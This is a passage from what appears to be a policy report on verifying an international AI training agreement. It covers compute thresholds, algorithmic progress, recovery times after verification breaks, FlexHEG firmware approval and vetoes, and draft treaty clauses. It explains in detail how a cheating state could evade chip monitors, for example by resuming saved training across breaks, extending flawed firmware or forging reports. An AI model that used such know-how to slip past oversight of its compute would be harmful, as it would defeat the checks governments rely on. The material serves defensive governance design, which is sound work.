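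The verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for cases where thousands of chips are used over multiple months. With the same assumptions about speed and utilisation, 5,000 chips working for 90 days would do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is more than Anthropic's proposed threshold, so checks on this scale would cover many runs that matter. But 100,000 chips could do the same work in four and a half days, and an inspector who looked only for months of suspicious activity would miss it.

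Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit, banning training above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring above 10^22. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. A cheater with 10,000 chips could exceed the ban in three days, but the resulting model would not necessarily be dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, which was already public when they wrote, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. If the danger begins at 10^26, the cheater would need 289 days to reach it, and the verifier would have that long to recover. A low limit therefore lengthens the tolerable delay only if the dangerous level turns out to be well above it.

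The cheater might also start from an existing model. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. A state that already had a strong pretrained model might therefore improve it considerably through reinforcement learning alone. The tolerable delay would then be shorter than the time needed for a complete training run.

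### Falling computing requirements

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year as developers find better methods. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of extra computation, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the computation grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The best models also gained 0.297 units a year that extra computation did not explain. To gain that much through computation alone, a developer would have needed about six times as much (*e*^(0.297/0.168)).

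This estimate is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold improvement each year, Llama 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older estimate of two- to sixfold. The table shows what different rates would mean for a cheater with 10,000 chips who wants the capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

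| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Run started today | Started after one year | Started after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 289 days | 289 days |
| Twofold | 289 days | 145 days | 72 days |
| Sixfold | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| Fiftyfold | 289 days | 6 days | 3 hours |

A cheater with few chips might finish sooner by waiting for better methods before starting. If the computation a run needs falls by a factor *a* each year, a run that would take *T* years today takes *T* × *a*^(−*t*) years when it starts *t* years from now. The cheater finishes earliest by waiting until the run would take 1/ln *a* years, which is about 204 days if *a* is 6. With 1,000 chips, a run started today would take nearly eight years. Waiting about 540 days first would cut the total, including the wait, to about two years. A hidden stock of chips that looks harmless when the parties sign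 could therefore matter well within the life of the agreement.

Algorithmic progress might slow under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If developers found large compute savings mainly because they were training larger and larger models, a cap on training would also reduce those savings. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the same effect in a related case, where AI systems improve AI software without more chips. Davidson thinks the effect is real but probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

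### Recovery times against training times

The table compares the recoveries described earlier with three run lengths: 29 days on 100,000 chips, 289 days on 10,000, and 48 days on 10,000 after a year of sixfold improvement. Each recovery time starts with the discovery, disclosure or proposal that set off the recovery, so it leaves out any time the problem went unnoticed.

| Recovery path | Case | Fix or new rule ready | Enforcement | Runs that finish before enforcement |
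|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Microsoft's stolen key, 2023 | 9 days | 12 days | None |
| Revocation | Intel key extracted with TEE.fail, 2025 | 12 days | When each verifier fetches the new list | Depends on the verifier |
| Patching | Intel's recovery 21, early data | Same day | Same day | None |
| Patching | Intel's recovery 21, default data | Same day | 365 days | All three |
| Patching | SGX flaw of August 2022 | About 52 days for half the motherboard lines, judging by six SGX flaws | 112 days | 29 and 48 days |
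| Replacement | Nintendo Switch, 2018 | About six months | Never; old consoles stayed in use | All three |
| Security Council | Inspections in Iraq, 1991 | 34 days | About 75 days, when inspectors arrived | 29 and 48 days |
| Treaty adjustment | Montreal Protocol, 2007 | 191 days | 427 days | All three |
| Change to an annex | Novichoks, 2018–2020 | 407 days | 600 days | All three |
| Standing commission | New START seals, 2012 | At most 594 days | Same day | Possibly all three |
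| New protocol | Additional Protocol | Five years and nine months | Still incomplete in 2023 | All three |

A verifier that counted only the time to a fix would wrongly judge some of these paths fast enough. Under Intel's default setting, all three runs would fit between the fix and its enforcement. In the Montreal Protocol's case, the 289-day run would finish during the wait for the new limits to take effect.

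Microsoft's 12 days look safe only because they exclude the time before discovery. Counted from 15 May, the earliest known intrusion, the exposure lasted at least 43 days. A cheater with 100,000 chips could have completed a run of 10^26 operations two weeks before Microsoft finished clearing the stolen key's credentials. In the invented case of the monitoring chip, nobody noticed the flaw for 120 days. That alone would exceed the tolerable delay in the 29-day and 48-day cases, and leave 169 days for the repair in the 289-day case.

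Rejecting a data centre's reports does not stop its chips, so a training run continues until somebody makes the operator stop. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a cheater could complete 200 days of a 289-day run during one break and the remaining 89 during the next. A tolerable delay of 289 days therefore has to cover all breaks combined, unless inspectors find and remove the saved work.

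Replacement is the slowest of the technical paths. The 14 to 18 months calculated earlier would outlast all three runs.

### The dispute over pace

How quickly these figures will shrink is disputed. Some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, expect AI systems to take over much of the work of improving AI, which would push yearly gains well above sixfold. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligent AI safe would need a slowdown of many years, and wants an international deal to provide it. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research, they might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

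Researchers on the other side expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of progress. AI may write code in minutes, but people still have to choose which experiments to run, wait for the results, decide whether to believe them and change how their organisations work. If these steps are the bottleneck, progress speeds up less than coding does.

Recent measurements offer some evidence for each side. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. Measured capabilities have not sped up as much, and researchers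 disagree about why.

AI progress can accelerate without AI speeding up AI research. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Coding assistants were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. If both companies sped up because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, the change could be a one-off.

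Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Both measure the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a task would take a person. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google observed. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much messy research AI can do alone. It is weaker evidence about the pace of AI research as a whole, since a tool that handles only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time.

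For a verifier, the dispute matters less in the first months of an agreement than later. It does not change the estimate that 100,000 chips need 29 days for 10^26 operations, because that estimate assumes no improvement in methods and no help from AI. But it does affect how long it will be before 10,000 chips could do the same job in a few weeks. The slower view is more reassuring if the parties mainly fear what AI will do to armies or economies than if they fear the model itself, because a cheater would still need time to put a new model to use.

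Underestimating the speed of progress is also more harmful than overestimating it. A verifier that wrongly expects fast progress will hurry its repairs and reject some honest states' evidence without good reason. If it wrongly expects slow progress, a cheater may finish a model that nobody can take back. This is a reason to plan around the shorter figures even if the slower forecast seems more likely.

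### Long halts and short pauses

The length of the agreement matters too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a halt or a general pause but wants US law to slow the use of AI to improve AI. Under his proposal, which Lifland quotes, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses that offer as hopelessly inadequate.

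Suppose several states adopted such a wait and checked one another's compliance. If the check failed on the first day and the repair took 112 days to enforce, as with the SGX flaw of 2022, even a 90-day wait would end before the check worked again. A cheater would not need a forbidden training run, since the model would already exist, and every day of early use would bring some benefit. Lifland's modelling suggests that applying the 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, so a company that ignored it throughout could gain a lead of roughly that size.

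The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades. In a ten-year halt, 112 days is about 3% of the term, and an 18-month replacement programme is only 15%. A slow repair would still leave most of the term protected, provided that nobody completed a dangerous run before the repair was finished.

But a long halt also has to last through more breaks. If each of Intel's two TCB recoveries a year fixed a flaw that let provers forge evidence, and each took 112 days to enforce, the check would be unreliable for 224 days a year. Most recoveries probably fix less serious flaws, but a cheater that could save its work from one break to the next would need only a few serious breaks.

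As training becomes more efficient, the same repair becomes less adequate every year. At the start of the halt, the repair's 112 days are well under the 289 days that a cheater with 10,000 chips would need for the training run. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the run would take less than 112 days after about six and a half months. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as training. Without such restrictions, and with the same chips and rate of improvement, the verifier would have to discover the break and complete the recovery within 48 days one year into the halt, and within eight days two years into it.

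## Writing recovery into an AI agreement in advance

A verifier with 48 days to recover from a break has no time to negotiate, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on who may approve a fix and what evidence they will accept until every data centre has installed it. The most detailed plan for approving fixes is in proposals for a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

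### How a FlexHEG would accept an update

A FlexHEG is a small processor attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. It monitors the chip's work and can report what it finds to a verifier, or stop the chip from breaking rules that the parties have loaded into the processor. In *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe how the parties could update those rules and the firmware that applies them.

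A phone accepts new firmware if its maker has signed it. A FlexHEG would instead store the public keys of *n* parties and accept an update only if at least *k* of them had signed it (k-of-n approval). The device would compute a hash of the new firmware, check each signature against it and count each party only once. The parties could require more signatures to replace the firmware completely than to change one number within an agreed range. An update could also change which parties sign later updates.

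Approving a fix doesn't ensure that operators install it or keep it. Rollback protection is meant to stop an operator from installing the new version, reporting it and then going back to the old one. The device keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses firmware with a lower number. An operator could still delay the update. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Part III*, the study's volume on international uses, that a state that waited until the others had updated would be the only one still able to break the new rules.

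Expiring licences limit that delay. A licence is a signed permission to use a chip for a set time, and it specifies the oldest firmware version it covers. The device stops the chip if the licence expires or the firmware is too old. Operators can bring licences in by any route, so data centres without an internet connection can use them too.

Suppose version 8 repairs a flaw in version 7, and licences last 90 days. A data centre that renewed its licence the day before the parties approved version 8 can keep using version 7 for another 89 days. If renewal dates are spread evenly, the average delay is about 45 days. Both figures exceed the 29 days in which 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations. Weekly licences would cut the delay to seven days at most, but operators would then depend on 52 deliveries a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending licences through a data diode, a link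 that physically carries data in only one direction, so operators need not fear that secrets will leave by the same route.

### Who can block an urgent fix

Suppose that five states, A to E, hold signing keys and that an update needs four signatures. One refusal makes no difference, because the other four states are enough. Two refusals block the update. In general,

*signatories needed to block = n − k + 1*

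Aarne and Petrie put the number of holdouts needed to keep signatures below the threshold at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With five signatories and a threshold of four, a single holdout would still leave the four signatures required.

| Signatures required | States that can block a fix | States, or stolen keys, that can pass a harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
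| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

With five signatories, the last two columns always add up to six, so any added protection against harmful updates makes useful ones easier to block. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, so their basic version requires every signature.

Suppose D has secretly found the flaw in version 7 and is using it to hide a forbidden training run. A researcher reports the same flaw, the maker prepares version 8, and A, B and C sign within a week. D can still block the fix if E doesn't sign either. E might hold back out of loyalty to D, because it has lost its key, or because it wants a month to check version 8 for backdoors, which is a reasonable request. D's own refusal would look no different from honest caution.

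The parties could set a lower threshold for security repairs, such as three signatures. But a device cannot determine whether new code only repairs a flaw, and three states might hide a restriction on the other two in a repair. It might be safer for all five states to examine and sign an emergency version in advance, one that lets chips run existing models but not train new ones. Any three states could then switch it on. E would have had its month before the emergency, and the parties could replace the emergency version whenever somebody found a flaw in it. Petrie and Aarne also consider a permanent fallback version that nobody can revoke, but they point out that nobody could patch a flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

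### A signatory that has escaped the rules

Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state finds a flaw that lets it quickly defeat a very large number of devices, then refuses to sign any change to the rules. Everyone else's chips would keep enforcing the limits, so the cheating state would be the only party not bound by them. They think even the possibility of this might make key states reject an agreement that relies on enforcement by the chips.

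Expiring updates could make this worse. In the basic version, each update lasts perhaps three months. If the signatories don't agree on the next one in time, every device locks and stops its AI chip, even if the chip is doing harmless work. A state that had defeated its own devices could refuse to sign the next update, which would shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group of signatories extend the life of the current version. This works well if the parties are arguing about new rules and the old version is sound, but it helps much less if the old version is the broken one. Suppose three of the five states can grant an extension. A, B and C can either extend version 7, which keeps the flaw in use, or let it lapse, which stops all chips except those D has already freed.

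Making extensions easier creates another risk. If one signature were enough, D could sign version 8 with the others and then secretly extend version 7 for some of its own data centres. The devices there could not detect that version 8 existed. To prevent conflicting approvals, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs, but they leave the details to further research.

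They consider agreements based on verification alone less exposed. In these agreements, the devices report what the chips do but lock nothing. If A, B and C catch D cheating, they can lift their own restrictions at once, so D gets only a short head start. A, B and C can also reject reports from version 7 without asking for D's signature.

A simple model shows why the head start matters. Two rivals each value the agreement at 1 and victory in an AI race at *W*, while defeat and catastrophe both count as 0. If *d* is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the first cheater's chance of winning a race, cheating does not pay as long as

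*W × (1 − d) × q < 1*

Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 for *W* and 0.1 for *d*, so cheating is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.74. If cheating is detected quickly, *q* might stay near 0.5, which makes the left side 0.675. If the other side's chips remain locked and *q* rises to 0.9, the left side is 1.215 and cheating is worthwhile. The result depends heavily on *W*, which nobody can measure. If a state values victory at 2, the threshold for *q* falls to 0.56, slightly above even odds.

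The model also assumes that the other side notices the cheating, but a verification break can hide it. A state that forges its reports gets a head start under either kind of agreement. Verification alone has an advantage only once somebody discovers the break, because the others can then act without the cheater's consent. But they could respond by starting a race with a large stock of unrestricted chips, and Aarne and Petrie expect that such a race could be very fast and dangerous. The parties would have less reason to race if they had other evidence to rely on.

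### Which layers can cover for one another

Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification could supply that evidence. They intend each layer, if fully built, to be able to verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What could put it out of action | What could cover for it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | A flaw in the chip or a stolen key | Network taps, or sensors combined with re-runs of declared jobs |
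| Network taps | A flaw in the taps, or traffic they cannot decrypt | On-chip features, or sensors combined with re-runs |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Tampering, or readings too imprecise to reveal the cheating | On-chip features or network taps |
| Whistleblower programmes | A small, loyal team under close watch | Technical layers and national intelligence |
| Staff interviews | Staff who lie well, or a refusal to admit interviewers | Technical layers and national intelligence |
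| National intelligence | Good counterintelligence | Technical layers and interviews |

Taps and sensors are the best backup when a chip is flawed. The verifier can have them made by suppliers it trusts, and their designers can put security first because the devices don't have to train models. But sensors measure a chip's work only roughly. In the earlier example of a hall with 100,000 chips, a 10% margin of error could conceal all 10,000 chips the prover had diverted. The parties might therefore agree to a lower training limit while they depend on sensors.

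Some layers would also fail together. Data from taps and sensors may be analyzed on the same trusted cluster, a group of computers that both sides have secured, and a flaw in that cluster could disable both layers. The three layers that rely on people work better when many people know about a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, but Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs, which would weaken all three layers. If a state expelled foreign inspectors, the verifier could no longer interview staff or check chips, taps and sensors for tampering. It would be left with national intelligence and any whistleblowers who managed to make contact.

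Shared weaknesses matter a great deal to the arithmetic. Suppose that two layers each catch 80% of violations. If they fail independently, both miss a violation 4% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that a shared flaw has disabled both, the figure becomes

*0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 13.6%*

A third layer with the same flaw would still leave the figure above 10%. A verifier choosing a backup should therefore care less about how good it is than about whether one mistake or government decision could remove both it and the first layer.

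### What to build first

Supporters of secure hardware can argue that only features inside the chip give a full view of its computation. Such a chip can prove that it followed a rule without revealing the model or the data, so states that would never let foreign inspectors read their code might accept it. If the chip can also enforce rules, the agreement does not depend on each government's willingness to stay in it each year. Work has to start early, because every chip sold without these features may stay in use for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, from the time a manufacturer starts work, chips with an integrated FlexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier development.

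The risk is a flaw that no update can fix, because the parties might then have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Devices attached to existing chips could be ready sooner and would be cheaper to replace. Petrie and Aarne favour building the FlexHEG into the network card, which links a chip to the rest of its cluster, and think a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years. If the card is flawed, the operator can replace it and keep the AI chip. Rival blocs could each supply one security processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to cheat. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, though both figures are illustrative.

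Attached devices are easier to separate from the chip than built-in ones. Baker and colleagues add that verifiers might need millions of attached devices, and that taps able to read all traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes starting with human inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies and data centres. They could question employees, examine hardware and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computing use, but they could not change anything. AI companies already log most of this for their own purposes, so access could be arranged quickly. AI systems could help inspectors search the logs.

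Human inspection can speed up recovery because inspectors can start looking for a new method of cheating the day after it is discovered, without waiting for new firmware or four signatures. Choussat and Khoja respond to the objection about trade secrets by arguing that states can already steal most of them. They think human inspection might support a slowdown for many years while the two countries develop better technology.

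But their plan relies on logs that the inspected companies keep, and DigiNotar's intruder showed that logs are of little use to an investigator once someone has altered them. A government could also move a forbidden project out of the companies. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' sales records with declared computing power and use satellite images and electricity-use data as further evidence. That should expose a large project more easily than a small one. Inspectors can also lose access for reasons unrelated to cheating, as they did under New START when the pandemic began.

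Auditors are the only realistic choice of the three for an agreement that has to start within months. Their access would also be useful later, because someone has to fit the attached devices, check the seals and count the old chips when new ones arrive. But governments might decide that auditors are good enough and delay the hardware until automation has left the auditors few people to question.

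### What Scher and colleagues' draft provides

Governments can obtain some of the authority they need before they know how they will use it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker recommended building an initial, incomplete verification system whose powers and precedents would let states close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The IAEA's experience after Iraq supports this, since the agency made changes much faster where it arguably already had the authority.

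The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would authorize a technical body from the start to choose and update the methods for checking how chips are used. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change the limits on training, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

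The emergency power does not mention the checking methods, which fall under a blunter rule. If the technical body finds that these methods no longer give enough assurance, the draft requires operators to power off the chips, and inspectors or other approved means to confirm that they stay off. This protects against cheating while the parties work on a repair.

But either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and a challenge inspection needs the consent of both, so the draft requires two signatures out of two, in the terms of the five-state example. The United States or China could therefore block both a finding that its own chips were no longer verifiable and a challenge inspection of them.

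### Clauses for the first break

An agreement could contain clauses along the following lines. The numbers are only starting points for negotiation.

1. Any two parties, or the technical body alone, may declare that a named check has broken. Within 24 hours, each party that relies on the check admits inspectors to the sites concerned, and they keep this access until the technical body certifies a repair.
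2. The technical body may change firmware versions, keys, sensors and sampling rates with immediate effect. A change lapses after 90 days unless the parties confirm it. A party may veto a new method, but its veto does not keep the old one valid.
3. Any company or government agency that learns of a flaw in monitoring equipment reports it to the technical body within 72 hours. The technical body informs all parties at the same time.
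4. The parties keep tested spare equipment under joint seal, including devices of a second design, and a standby authority that can certify keys.
5. Twice a year, the technical body rehearses a break at a working data centre.

A declared break should be easier for a government to accept than an IAEA special inspection, because it would blame the equipment, while special inspections amounted to an accusation. Scher and colleagues also require access within 24 hours for challenge inspections, but cap these at 20 a year in each country. Inspections prompted by a flaw in a common chip could use up that allowance in days, so visits after a declared break should not count towards it. A country might also raise a false alarm to get inspectors into a rival's laboratories. To discourage this, the agreement could limit inspectors' questions to facts that the broken check used to establish.

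The amendment clause goes further than the simplified treaty procedures described earlier, because changes take effect before anyone can object. Its most important rule is that if D vetoes version 8, D's reports from version 7 still stop counting. Under a power-off rule like Scher and colleagues', D's chips have to stop too. D would then have a reason to sign. The United States and China might well refuse to give up so much control, but a veto that preserves a broken check protects whichever of them is cheating.

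No clause can force an intelligence agency to reveal a flaw it wants to exploit. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would at least protect employees and suppliers who report evasion of the checks, and cancel any secrecy agreement that forbids such reports. But it also restricts research that would "undermine verification", which someone could read as a ban on looking for flaws, so security testers would need an explicit exemption. Higher rewards for testers would also help. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offer more than $100,000 even for a critical hardware flaw, which a government planning to cheat could easily outbid.

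Spare equipment of the same design would have the same flaw, which is why a second design is needed. Inspectors should also test the spares before they are needed. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if 1,000 devices have been sabotaged, testing one device in every 1,000 gives a 63% chance of examining at least one of them, and testing one in every 200 raises the chance to over 99%. Storing millions of spare AI chips would be too expensive, so the agreement would also have to allow new ones to be made. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Council cap chip production at a level that allows for ageing chips and modest growth, and a mass replacement would need an exception. The draft already treats discarded chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction, which would make it harder to hide old chips during a replacement.

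Rehearsals would have to use real equipment and real signatures, since SHECA had a published plan and still missed its deadline two months later. The agreement could require each signatory to sign a harmless update within 48 hours, which would reveal a lost key or an absent official before an emergency. The technical body could also switch off a data centre's on-chip reports for a week and ask the operator to hide a small, harmless training job from the remaining verification layers. If the inspectors failed to find it, the parties would know how far to lower the training limit in a real break.
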